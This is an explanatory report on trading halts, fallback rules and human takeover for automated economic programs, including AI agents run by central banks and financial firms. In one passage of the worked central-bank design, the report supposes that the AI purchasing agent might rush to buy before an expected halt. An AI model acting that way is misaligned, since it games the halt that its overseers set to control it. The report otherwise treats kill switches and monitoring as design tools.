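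Many smaller exchange-traded funds did much worse. These funds trade like shares but hold baskets of securities, so their prices should stay close to the value of what they hold. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 19% of them fell 20% or more, and that the SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that more than 1,000 of the halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, which works out to an average of more than three each.

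One reason was that traders did not know what the funds were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. A five-minute pause did not help much if the shares inside a fund had still not opened when the pause ended. In the opening minutes, the number of shares on offer near the best prices of exchange-traded products was also more than 90% below normal. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, likewise attributes the pauses to a surge in trading while the traders who normally supply liquidity withdrew.

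The auctions also had price limits. *Call Auction Volatility Extensions* describes how the limit on the opening auction blocked price discovery and pushed volatility into ordinary trading. A limit on a reopening auction can do the same. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40 a share, but panic selling has driven its price to $32.40, and the auction can move the price by at most 5%. The fund then reopens at about $34 with many buyers still waiting, and they push the price to the top of its new band and trigger another pause.

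The price bands also made it easier for prices to fall than to recover, because they were twice as wide before 9:45 as after it. The fund could drop from $40 to $32.40 in two steps with the early 10% band, but would need five steps to recover with the later 5% band, and each step could bring another pause. Large investment firms later told the SEC that the narrowing at 9:45 had impeded price discovery as markets recovered.

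The market-wide circuit breaker, meanwhile, did not trip. The published S&P 500 index fell by only 5.2%, although the shares in SPY fell by 8% at their latest traded prices, because the index still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened in New York. Prices recovered within minutes, so a 15-minute halt of the whole market might have been a false halt. But stale data prevented the halt, and on a worse day the same flaw could have concealed a real danger.

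### How the reopening rules changed

The exchanges also had no common procedure for reopening a stock, as the ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, complained in *Traders, Start Your Engines*. If a stock's main exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it on their own.

The SEC ended this in January 2017 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market*, Federal Register, 2017). Other exchanges must now wait for the main exchange to reopen the stock, however long that takes, unless the main exchange reports a technical failure. No exchange may resume trading without price bands.

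From November 2017, exchanges also extended a reopening auction if it produced no price within its limit, and widened the limit with each extension. Suppose the limit starts at 5% and widens by five percentage points every five minutes. The fund that had fallen to $32.40 could then reopen at $40 after four extensions. One pause of about 25 minutes would replace a series of short ones. Hysteresis had the same effect in case B, where it made halts rarer but longer.

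NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, widened the limit only in the direction of the unfilled orders. It also restricted new orders and cancellations just before the auction so that they could not worsen the imbalance (Federal Register, 2017). It introduced a type of order that takes part only in the auction and only on the side short of orders. An agency restarting a buying program could similarly invite offers from farmers before its first purchase.

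There is little direct evidence that the new procedure works. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019), the exchanges reported stable prices after reopenings, including during turbulent February 2018. They had not yet published an analysis of the data, and no day like 24 August had tested the changes. The same order ended the double-width bands at the opening. More than 21% of all pauses and instances of a price reaching the edge of its band had occurred in the five minutes after the bands narrowed.

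The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges' latest review, found no need to adjust the bands further, though the exchanges are preparing new bands for overnight trading.

A less conspicuous change had the clearest measured effect. When a stock did not trade in its opening auction, the exchanges had been calculating its first price band from an inaccurate reference price, which triggered pauses unrelated to real volatility. The exchanges needed to prevent these pauses rather than improve how trading restarted after them. The SEC approved a correction in April 2016, and Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after it took effect.

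## Deciding what takes over while automation is halted

A halt stops the program, but some policy always continues. While the wheat agency's program is off, the purchasing officers' fixed daily tonnage is the country's grain policy. That is a very simple rule, and the agency could instead have frozen the program's last order or let the officers use their own judgment. The best choice depends on what the program controls:

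| | Freeze the last setting | Simple rule | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | The rate stays where it is | The Taylor rule | A committee, within days |
| Currency purchases | The same daily amount, the same holdings or the same exchange rate | A fixed amount after a large move | A trading desk, within minutes |
| Benefit payments | Everyone receives last month's amount | A flat amount for everyone who qualifies | Caseworkers, for a small share of cases |

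If expected inflation falls while an interest rate is frozen, the real cost of borrowing rises, as it does at the lower bound. The damage builds slowly, though. In Wang, Feinstein and Chen's simulated economy, never changing the rate was only about 5% worse than following the Taylor rule. A central bank can therefore leave the rate alone until its committee meets. The Federal Reserve's committee has eight scheduled meetings a year and can act between them, as it did in March 2020.

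When a halt freezes a currency-purchase program, it could freeze the daily order, the holdings or the exchange rate. Suppose the program buys $20 million on an ordinary day but bought $90 million on the day of the halt. Freezing the daily order means buying $900 million over the next ten trading days, compared with $200 million at the usual pace. Freezing the holdings means buying nothing. Freezing the exchange rate means buying as much as is needed to hold it, which could be any amount. The Swiss National Bank refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs from September 2011, but gave up in January 2015 because it expected to have to buy ever more euros.

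A halt usually starts in abnormal conditions, so the program's last setting is likely to be abnormal too. It is safer to freeze the program at its average setting over an ordinary month.

Freezing works better for benefits, but only for people who already receive them. Suppose an office pays 100,000 households, and each month 4,000 households start to qualify and 4,000 stop. After three months of frozen payments, about 12,000 eligible households are going unpaid and about 12,000 ineligible ones are still being paid. The office can recover overpayments later, but a family that goes unpaid may lose its home.

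Caseworkers could not take over the whole job. At 20 minutes a case, 100,000 cases would occupy about 200 caseworkers for the month, while the 4,000 new claims would need only about eight. The sensible fallback here is to keep payments frozen for existing recipients and have caseworkers handle new claims.

A halt can also interrupt a payment run. If the program stops after paying 60,000 of 100,000 households, and the fallback then pays all 100,000, the first 60,000 receive two payments. *Frontier and agentic AI*, an insights paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), includes completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes in its chapter on recovery. The fallback needs a record of what the program has already done, preferably one that the program did not write.

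### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aircraft engineers have a standard pattern for this problem. A sophisticated controller may perform better than a simple one, but nobody can prove that it is always safe. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a design called Simplex, in which the sophisticated controller runs the system while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

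Engineers first work out the range of conditions from which the simple controller can bring the system back to normal. A monitor then switches to that controller before the system leaves the range. Only the monitor and the simple controller need to be verified, which makes the design attractive when the main controller is a learned program that nobody fully understands.

The pattern also changes how an agency should set its threshold. In case A, deviations grow by 10% a period when the program is off, so a halt at 5 turned a shock of 6 into a runaway. Suppose the agency now has a fallback that can reduce the deviation by 0.7 points a period. During a halt, the deviation x follows

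x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) − 0.7

At a deviation of 7, the fallback only just offsets the growth. Below 7 it wins, and above 7 it loses. A shock of 6 falls to 5.9 and then 5.8, and is back below 5 after eight periods. But if the fallback takes two periods to start, the shock has already grown to 7.3, and the fallback cannot bring it down. With a delay of d periods, the deviation at the moment of the halt must be below

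7 / 1.1^d

This is 5.8 for a delay of two periods and 4.8 for a delay of four. The weaker or slower the fallback, the earlier the agency has to switch to it.

The pattern is less reliable in an economy than in an aircraft. Engineers know the equations of flight well enough to calculate what the simple controller can handle, but economists disagree about whether deviations grow or shrink on their own. The two controllers may also share a weakness. If the wheat agency's price feed is wrong, a fallback rule that uses the same feed will be wrong too. A fixed tonnage avoids this because it does not depend on the price.

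### Stabilisers that are always on

Tax and benefit systems are a fallback that no one needs to activate. *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) estimates that these systems absorb 32% of the loss in the United States and 38% in the European Union when all incomes fall by the same percentage. This protects household budgets, but the estimates do not show how much it stabilizes the whole economy.

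*The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle* (McKay and Reis, 2016) uses a model to compare how much the economy fluctuates with strong and weak stabilisers. In the model, some households own the firms and can insure themselves against bad luck, while the rest may lose their jobs and can prepare only by saving. Firms change their prices only occasionally, and the central bank follows an interest-rate rule. The government taxes income, profits, property and sales, and pays unemployment and other benefits.

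The stabilisers steadied total consumption but had little effect on the volatility of output. The textbook mechanism, in which steadier take-home pay leads to steadier spending, contributed almost nothing. Programs that redistribute income or insure people against job loss could have a larger effect, because they move money to people who spend most of what they receive and reduce people's need to save in case they lose their jobs.

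The stabilisers mattered more when interest rates were stuck at their lower bound, because the central bank could no longer compensate for weak stabilisers by cutting rates further. An agency therefore can't judge a fallback by how little it seems to add while the main program is running.

### Benefits that start at a threshold

Other stabilisers start only when an index crosses a threshold. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. When a state's unemployment is high, a federal-state program called Extended Benefits adds 13 weeks, or 20 in some cases, without a legislative vote each time.

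Every state must use a trigger that starts extra benefits when the 13-week average insured unemployment rate is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. States can also adopt a second trigger, which requires a three-month average total unemployment rate of at least 6.5% and at least 10% above the rate for the same period in either of the previous two years. Once the extra benefits start or stop, they stay on or off for at least 13 weeks.

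The insured unemployment rate is a poor index for this purpose. It counts only people receiving regular benefits, so anyone who uses up their 26 weeks drops out of it. The rate can therefore fall because more people have run out of regular benefits and need the extra weeks.

This helps explain why the extra benefits often start late. After the recession that began in December 2007, Congress passed an emergency extension in June 2008, before the standing program had started in most states. Many states adopted the more responsive second trigger only in 2009, when the federal government temporarily took over the states' half of the cost. Congress also passed emergency extensions in 1991, 2002 and 2020, so it has repeatedly had to supplement an automatic rule that was supposed to work without new legislation.

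The comparison with earlier years makes the benefits end early as well. Suppose unemployment in a state rises from 5% to 9% and stays there. After two years at 9%, the second trigger requires 9.9%, so the extra benefits stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen. Congress anticipated this and in December 2010 let states compare with three earlier years instead of two, but that only postponed the problem. During 2012 the extra weeks ended in state after state, while national unemployment was still around 8%.

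A program can also start by mistake, and researchers have used such mistakes. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019), in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, compared the unemployment rates officials saw at the time with later, corrected figures. In April 2013 the corrected rate was 6.9% in both Louisiana and Wisconsin, but Louisiana's was first reported as 5.9%, so unemployed people there could receive benefits for 14 fewer weeks.

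Errors like this make it possible to separate the effect of longer benefits from the effect of a weak job market. Extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks during the Great Recession raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. The extension therefore caused little of the feedback that critics of long benefits describe, in which benefits discourage people from taking jobs, push the index further above the threshold and keep the program running.

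### The Sahm rule and its false signal

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019). The Sahm rule triggers when the three-month average of US unemployment is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The government would then send households payments totaling about 0.7% of GDP in the first year. Because the rule measures the rise in unemployment, it does not depend on what level counts as normal.

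Until 2024, the rule had signalled every recession since 1970 within a few months of its start, with no false alarms. In July 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.3%, and the rule's measure rose to 0.53 points. No recession followed, and the economy grew at an annual rate of about 3% in that quarter.

Sahm had warned that this might happen because many immigrants and other newcomers were looking for work. Suppose 36 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, a rate of 3.6%. If six newcomers start looking for jobs and have not yet found any, the rate rises to 4.2%, which is enough to trigger the rule even though nobody has lost a job. The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold had failed in the opposite way, partly because people stopped looking for work.

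If Congress had adopted the proposal, the false signal would have triggered roughly $200 billion in payments that the economy did not need. A program that paid a twelfth of the total each month, and only while the signal lasted, would have paid about a quarter of it, because the measure was back below 0.5 by October. But in a real recession, the same program would deliver help more slowly.

### Colombia's currency rule

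Colombia's central bank has used a threshold rule to trade currency. It compared the peso's exchange rate with its average over the previous 20 trading days. When the gap passed a set size, which ranged from 2% to 5% over the years, the bank auctioned options, usually worth about $180 million. The options gave holders the right to buy dollars from the bank if the peso had fallen, or to sell dollars to it if the peso had risen. These trades pushed the peso back towards its recent average.

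The effect of such trades is normally hard to measure because a central bank intervenes on days when the currency is already moving. *Effective Sterilized Foreign Exchange Intervention?* (Kuersteiner, Phillips and Villamizar-Villegas, 2018) gets around this by comparing days just on either side of the threshold. With a threshold of 4%, days with gaps of 3.9% and 4.1% are much alike, except that the rule acts only at 4.1%. The interventions moved the peso in the intended direction, but the effect lasted only two to three weeks.

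*The Effectiveness of FX Interventions* (Arango-Lozano, Menkhoff, Rodríguez-Novoa and colleagues) combines the results of many studies and finds that buying $1 billion weakens the buying country's currency by about 1% on average. At that rate, $180 million would move a currency by about 0.2%, though the effect is probably larger in a small market like Colombia's.

An agency could fall back on a rule like this for a couple of weeks while it repairs its program. The rule would not help against a slow depreciation, because the 20-day average follows the exchange rate. If the dollar gained 0.35% against the peso every day, it would rise by 23% in 60 trading days without ever being 4% above its 20-day average.

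### How quickly people can take over

People can respond to situations that no rule anticipated, but they need time to understand what is happening. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee's trading agent had an escape time of 20 seconds, so the slowest of these drivers would have been too late even if detection had been instant. An agency should plan for its slowest handover rather than the average one.

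A handover also tends to come when taking control is hardest. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. The pilots, who had the same bad readings, put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

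People under pressure can make a fault worse even when they have more time. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the SEC, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Disconnecting the system would have cost much less.

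### How people lose the skill

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need and leaves them with the hardest cases. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still handled the controls reasonably well but had more trouble with mental tasks the automation usually handled, such as tracking their position and noticing a failed instrument.

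More recent evidence comes from a medical study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so some other change over those months may explain the drop. Still, a drop of about a fifth within months is a warning to any agency that plans to rely on officials who have stopped doing the work.

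The wheat agency's fixed tonnage takes little skill to carry out, which is a good reason to choose it. If an agency's fallback requires judgment, its staff have to stay in practice. The random pauses used to test whether a program dampens or amplifies shocks could also provide that practice. If the program is off on one trading day in ten, the officers get about 25 days of practice a year. Those days would all fall in calm conditions, so the officers would also need to rehearse crises.

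### The 2026 guidance on human oversight

Financial authorities have begun to say what people should do when AI agents carry out most of the work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, offers banks and other firms non-binding practices to choose from in its consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

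The draft accepts that people cannot monitor every decision of every agent in real time as the use of agents grows. As a rough illustration, if a bank runs 1,000 agents that each take 300 steps a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check a step, the bank needs more than 300 full-time checkers. For highly autonomous systems, the FSB instead describes "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy the system has, set its limits and manage its overall effect.

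The draft still suggests human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original task, although The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* emphasises the shift away from approving individual actions. The draft also suggests approval, or sign-off by two people, for transactions above a certain value. Firms could also deny agents direct access to payment systems.

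The final version, published in October, moved further towards human control. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans. Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought approvals were less important than firms retaining overall accountability.

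The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together market regulators, published its own toolkit in May. It is for supervisors and is also non-binding, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) explains, and it covers every type of AI, including agents. According to the software vendor ipushpull, the toolkit sets out four levels of human oversight, from people in full control to people out of the loop, and supervisors should determine which level applies to each use of AI. The level also suggests how well people could take over if the AI were halted, since a firm should not assume that people who have been out of the loop for a year can step in at short notice.

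The draft's description of a kill switch comes closest to a fallback rule. The switch can shut a system down completely or move it in stages from autonomous to human operation. Banks seem to be considering similar measures. In its reply to the consultation, JPMorganChase lists circuit breakers, human override and escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions among the practices it has identified for governing agents.

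Switching to human operation works only if people can handle the volume. Suppose 40 payments a day normally exceed the value that requires approval, and staff can check 100. If payments get larger in a crisis and 1,000 a day exceed that value, the queue grows by 900 a day. The approval rule then effectively halts most of these payments, although nobody decided to halt them. An agency can also cause this kind of backlog if its kill switch sends every decision to the same few officials.

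The rule should therefore state what happens to a request that nobody answers in time. If the program amplifies shocks, as the wheat-buying program does, the request should lapse. If the program dampens them, the request should go through, up to a cap, because otherwise delays in review would remove the stabiliser when the economy needs it.

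## Testing the rule before use and judging its record

Halts happen on bad days, so the hours after a halt tend to look bad whatever the halt did. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) estimate that pauses at the opening of the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced volatility by about 31%. Yet the paused shares were about 17% more volatile in their first half hour of trading than shares that opened normally, even after allowing for the company, the date and recent volatility. That comparison is misleading because the news that caused the pauses also made the shares volatile.

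One remedy is to compare each halt with a similar period when trading continued. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) matched trading halts with periods of the same length, at the same time of day and after price moves of the same size. Volatility was 50% to 115% higher on the first full trading day after a halt than after a matched period. This does not prove that halts cause volatility, because two shares can both fall 4% when only one has an important announcement pending.

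### Near misses

Comparing halts with moments when the index almost reached the threshold introduces a bias that is easy to miss. Suppose a halt starts at a fall of 10%, a share is down 9%, and its price typically moves about one point at random over the next 15 minutes. About a third of such shares will reach 10% and count as halts. The rest are the near misses, and they recover by almost half a point on average because the shares that fell further are no longer in the group. Compared with them, the halted shares seem to have missed a recovery.

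In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this bias by setting an imaginary threshold of 7% for London shares whose real thresholds were 10% or more. They compared shares that crossed 7% with shares that just missed it. Although neither group had a trading halt, the shares that crossed were afterwards more volatile and 29 percentage points more likely to keep moving in the same direction.

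To avoid the bias, they measured what happened to all the other shares after trading in one share halted or nearly halted. In July and August 2011, the other shares were about 7% less volatile after a halt than after a near miss at a similar date and time. The difference is barely statistically significant, and about two fifths of it was already present in the 15 minutes before the halt or near miss. The wheat agency could use the same method by tracking the price of barley, but this would only show whether a halt calms related markets.

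### Cases on either side of the threshold

The study of Colombia's currency rule compared days just below the threshold with days just above it. This method avoids the near-miss bias because it keeps every case, whatever happens next. If the wheat agency used it, an evening at 7.9% would stay in the comparison even if the gap passed 8% the next day.

This method measures the effect of a halt only near the threshold. A halt that helps at 8% might do harm at 15%. The method also fails if someone can control which side of the threshold the index falls on, as when a merchant holds the gap at 7.9%.

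Kasahara and Yamada derived their 31% estimate from differences in how Tokyo's rules treated shares in 500 large companies between 2014 and 2021. The exchange sets its limits in yen, so a share priced at 990 yen pauses after a move of 15 yen, or 1.5%, while one priced at 1,010 yen pauses only after a move of 30 yen, or 3%. News that would move both prices by 2% pauses only the first share, even if the companies are similar.

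Pauses reduced volatility least when they were most needed, by about 16% on the days with the largest overnight market moves, compared with 39% on other days. The estimate also comes mostly from small price moves at the opening, so it provides little evidence about halts in a crash.

### Introducing the rule in stages

Shares on both sides of Tokyo's limits trade under the same rule, so comparing them cannot show how the rule changes behaviour before a halt. Hautsch and Horvath compared US data from before and after pauses were introduced and found that traders behave differently when a pause is merely possible. Other things also changed between the two periods, so the rule may not explain all of the difference.

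An authority can deal with both problems by introducing the rule in some markets before others, in random order. Suppose a food agency runs programs in twenty separate markets, where prices move by 2% on a typical day. It introduces the rule in ten of them, chosen at random. The typical move falls to 1.6% in those ten and rises to 2.2% in the others. The estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 0.6 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first ten markets would have shown a reduction of only 0.4.

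US exchanges introduced their single-stock pauses in stages in 2010 and 2011, starting with the largest companies, so the stocks with and without pauses differed from the outset. The comparison also requires fairly separate markets. If a halt calms neighbouring markets, as it seems to have done in London, the comparison understates the benefit. A central bank with one currency cannot use this method.

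### Running the same crash twice

These comparisons all need many halts. Kasahara and Yamada had more than 77,000 pauses to study, while a public agency might have three. The agency could instead simulate the same shock with and without the rule, as Wang and Saxena did.

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a test bed for such comparisons. It simulates a market in one asset, in which a large sale arrives at a set time. The sale can turn into a crash if a trader who has borrowed money has to sell as the price falls, or if the dealer who posts most of the standing orders withdraws them.

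Before the sale, an AI agent must choose between making the indebted trader sell half its position early and posting a standing offer to buy. The simulator then runs both interventions with identical random numbers. The agent's regret is the difference between the better result and the result of its choice, and it mostly reflects how far and how long the price stays below its earlier level.

GPT-5.6 Luna made 48 decisions in each of four conditions, across 24 new markets:

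| What Luna could use | Average regret | Best choices out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the market without a crash | 8.9 | 30 |
| The summary and crash results from an unrelated market | 6.5 | 33 |
| The summary and experiments on a full copy of the market | 3.8 | 37 |
| The summary and experiments on a simpler copy | 2.7 | 44 |

Experiments on the full copy reduced average regret by 57%. Part of that gain may come from seeing any crash data at all, because the experiments' advantage over results from an unrelated market could be due to chance. The simpler copy, in which one trader's mix of strategies stayed fixed, did no worse than the full one. Two other models left more than half of their decisions unfinished. In an earlier exploratory round, however, all four models tested had lower regret with experiments.

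In a side check in the earlier round, Lu and colleagues ran both interventions on the copy and automatically picked the one with the higher score. This gave the best choice in 46 or 47 of 48 cases, compared with 39 to 43 for Luna, which was given only summaries of its experiments. An agency with a simulator should therefore run every option and compare the scores itself.

That success rate is inflated because the copy shared most of its equations with the market it imitated. A simulator of a real economy would be much less accurate. Neither intervention is a trading halt, and the agent could not choose to do nothing, so an agency that adapts *CrashGym* should add both options.

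### A worked design: buying dollars for a central bank

Central banks already use programs that split up large currency orders and time the pieces, according to BIS's *FX execution algorithms*. Suppose one central bank goes further and lets an AI agent decide how many dollars to buy each day to build up its reserves, usually $100 million. Central Banking's *Chile’s central bank aims to boost reserves by 28%* (2023) describes a real plan to buy $40 million a day through auctions.

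Let x be the percentage by which the dollar is above its normal price, and q the day's purchases in millions of dollars. Then:

x(t+1) = 0.9 · x(t) + 0.005 · (q − 100) + news

With the usual purchases, a tenth of any gap closes each day. An extra $100 million raises the dollar by 0.5%, about five times the average effect that Arango-Lozano and colleagues found, because this market is small.

The bank first has to find out whether the feedback loop amplifies or dampens shocks. The agent has learned that a rising dollar often keeps rising, so it buys an extra $30 million for each point of x. These purchases amplify shocks by making the gap grow by 5% a day instead of shrink by 10%. If news typically moves the index by 0.7 points a day, the bank could detect this amplification in about 200 trading days by switching at random between buying the agent's amount and buying a flat $100 million.

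Past episodes are a poor substitute for this test. In October 2023, after buying $3.68 billion, Chile's central bank suspended its purchases because of growing tension in global markets, according to its *Minuta suspensión programas de reducción de la posición vendedora NDF* (2023). The peso had just fallen 9% between two policy meetings, and LatinNews' *Chile lowers interest rates* (2023) notes that Bloomberg listed the purchases among the causes. But the bank had also been cutting interest rates, so the fall alone can't show how much the purchases contributed.

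For its index, the bank compares each day's median dollar price with the average price over the previous quarter. A quarterly average does not follow a slow fall in the currency as closely as Colombia's 20-day average did. The drawback is that a lasting fall can keep purchases halted until the next quarter.

The bank sets the threshold at 5% because it expects companies with dollar debts to panic at about 8%. With flat purchases, the index would be above 5% on only about one day in 1,000. If the index were just below 5% one evening, it would take news worth about 3.6 points, five times the usual amount, to push it to 8% the next day.

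The restriction lets the agent buy at most $100 million a day when the dollar is above its normal price, and nothing when it is above the 5% threshold. The agent may buy more when the dollar is below its normal price, because those purchases push the price back towards normal.

Mexico used a similar one-sided rule from 1996 to 2001. Its central bank auctioned options that let commercial banks sell it dollars only when the peso was stronger than its average over the previous 20 working days. The banks used $12.2 billion of the $16.3 billion on offer. Sidaoui, in *Policies for international reserve accumulation under a floating exchange rate regime*, judges that the policy caused no severe distortions, though he was a deputy governor of the central bank that ran it.

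The bank can publish its threshold because traders who expect a halt will sell dollars early, as the farmers did with their wheat. Those sales will move the index away from the threshold. The agent might still rush to buy before a halt, so the bank lowers the agent's target by $100 million for each day the agent is halted.

Purchases resume at no more than $100 million a day once the index is below 2%. The bank spreads the missed purchases over the following year.

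Reserve purchases can be postponed, so the fallback during a price halt is to buy nothing. If the government needs dollars in the meantime, the bank supplies them from its existing reserves. Russia's central bank planned to do this for the finance ministry in 2018, according to *CBR suspends foreign currency purchases tied to the fiscal rule* (2018) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. If the agent stops because of a software fault while the index is low, staff hold a daily auction for $100 million instead.

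### A tempting change that destabilises the rule

Suppose the finance ministry wants the bank to meet its annual target on schedule, so the bank tells the agent to make up all missed purchases within five trading days of a restart and exempts those purchases from the cap.

Now suppose fear of sanctions adds 0.4 points to the index every day. With flat purchases, the index would settle at 4%, below the threshold. One bad day takes it to 5.2% and halts the agent, and this is what follows:

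| Halt | Days halted | Missed purchases at restart | Daily purchases after restart | Days until the next halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | $700 million | $240 million | 4 |
| Second | 7 | $840 million | $268 million | 4 |
| Third | 8 | $968 million | $294 million | 3 |
| Fourth | 7 | $1,087 million | $317 million | 3 |

The extra purchases push the index back over 5% before the agent has caught up, so each halt adds to the backlog. Over these 43 days the bank buys about $3.87 billion. If it had written off the missed purchases, it would have bought $3.6 billion, with only one halt. Traders who know about the catch-up would also buy dollars during each halt, which would keep the price from falling.

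A simulation that tests only a sudden shock would miss this fault. After a single jump to 6% with no further pressure, the same catch-up rule raises the index to only 2.9%, and no second halt follows. The bank also has to test the rule against pressure that lasts for weeks.

Russia's central bank had a similar problem in August 2018. It was buying foreign currency for the finance ministry, at a planned 16.7 billion roubles ($263 million) a day, according to TASS (2018). The rouble was falling, so the bank stopped buying for six days, but the ministry's monthly plan stayed the same. A currency dealer quoted in Business Recorder's *Russian rouble extends losses as central bank resumes buying FX* estimated that meeting the plan by the end of the month would take $360 million a day.

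The bank resumed on 17 August with larger purchases. Within a week the rouble had fallen to its lowest level since early 2016 and the bank had again stopped buying, according to The Moscow Times' *Bank of Russia Halts Ruble Slide by Stopping FX Purchases*. A currency crisis in Turkey and the threat of US sanctions were also pushing the rouble down, so the larger purchases may have played only a small part.

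The Bank of Russia was more cautious the next time it restarted purchases. It resumed regular purchases in January 2019 and from February made up the missed ones over 36 months, as BOFIT's *Central Bank of Russia resumes forex-buying mandated by fiscal rule* (2019) describes. This added only 2.8 billion roubles a day to regular purchases of 15.6 billion. The bank's *Banking sector liquidity and financial markets* (2019) reported that the January restart had no major effect on the exchange rate, though calmer markets may have helped. After a later suspension, the bank again spread out the missed purchases, this time over 2025.

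### Warning signs in operation

A well-tested rule can still develop faults, and some show up in its daily record long before there are enough halts for a proper study. Frequent halts are the easiest fault to notice. Moise (2023) lists too many halts in large stocks among the problems with the first US single-stock pauses. Erroneous trades triggered some of those halts.

Clustering near a limit can mean that people are responding to the limit itself. In Tokyo, prices implied by early orders clustered around a 10% fall. Kasahara and Yamada attribute this to traders anchoring their orders to the daily limits they expected.

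Trouble after a restart may mean the halt was too short for people to absorb the news. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *NASDAQ Trading Halts*, found that volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level when trading resumed after five minutes of quoting. It rose much less when trading resumed the next day after 90 minutes of quoting, though investors had also had a night to think.

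Each sign can also have an innocent cause, so the agency should check before it changes the rule:

| Warning sign | Fault it suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent halts | The threshold is too low for current volatility, or the data contain errors | Look for faulty readings, then count how often the index would have crossed a higher threshold |
| The index often stops just short of the threshold | People who profit from the program, or the program itself, are holding it there | Find out whose trades stop the movement |
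| The index moves faster as it nears the threshold | People are acting early because the halt is long or takes away something they need | Compare with equally large moves before the rule existed |
| Halts recur soon after a restart | The program still has its fault, it restarts too early, or it is catching up on missed actions | Compare the program's orders after the restart with its usual orders |
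| The index gets worse while the program is off | The program was dampening the shock, or the fallback is too weak | Compare with similar markets where the program does not operate, then try a restart at a capped size |
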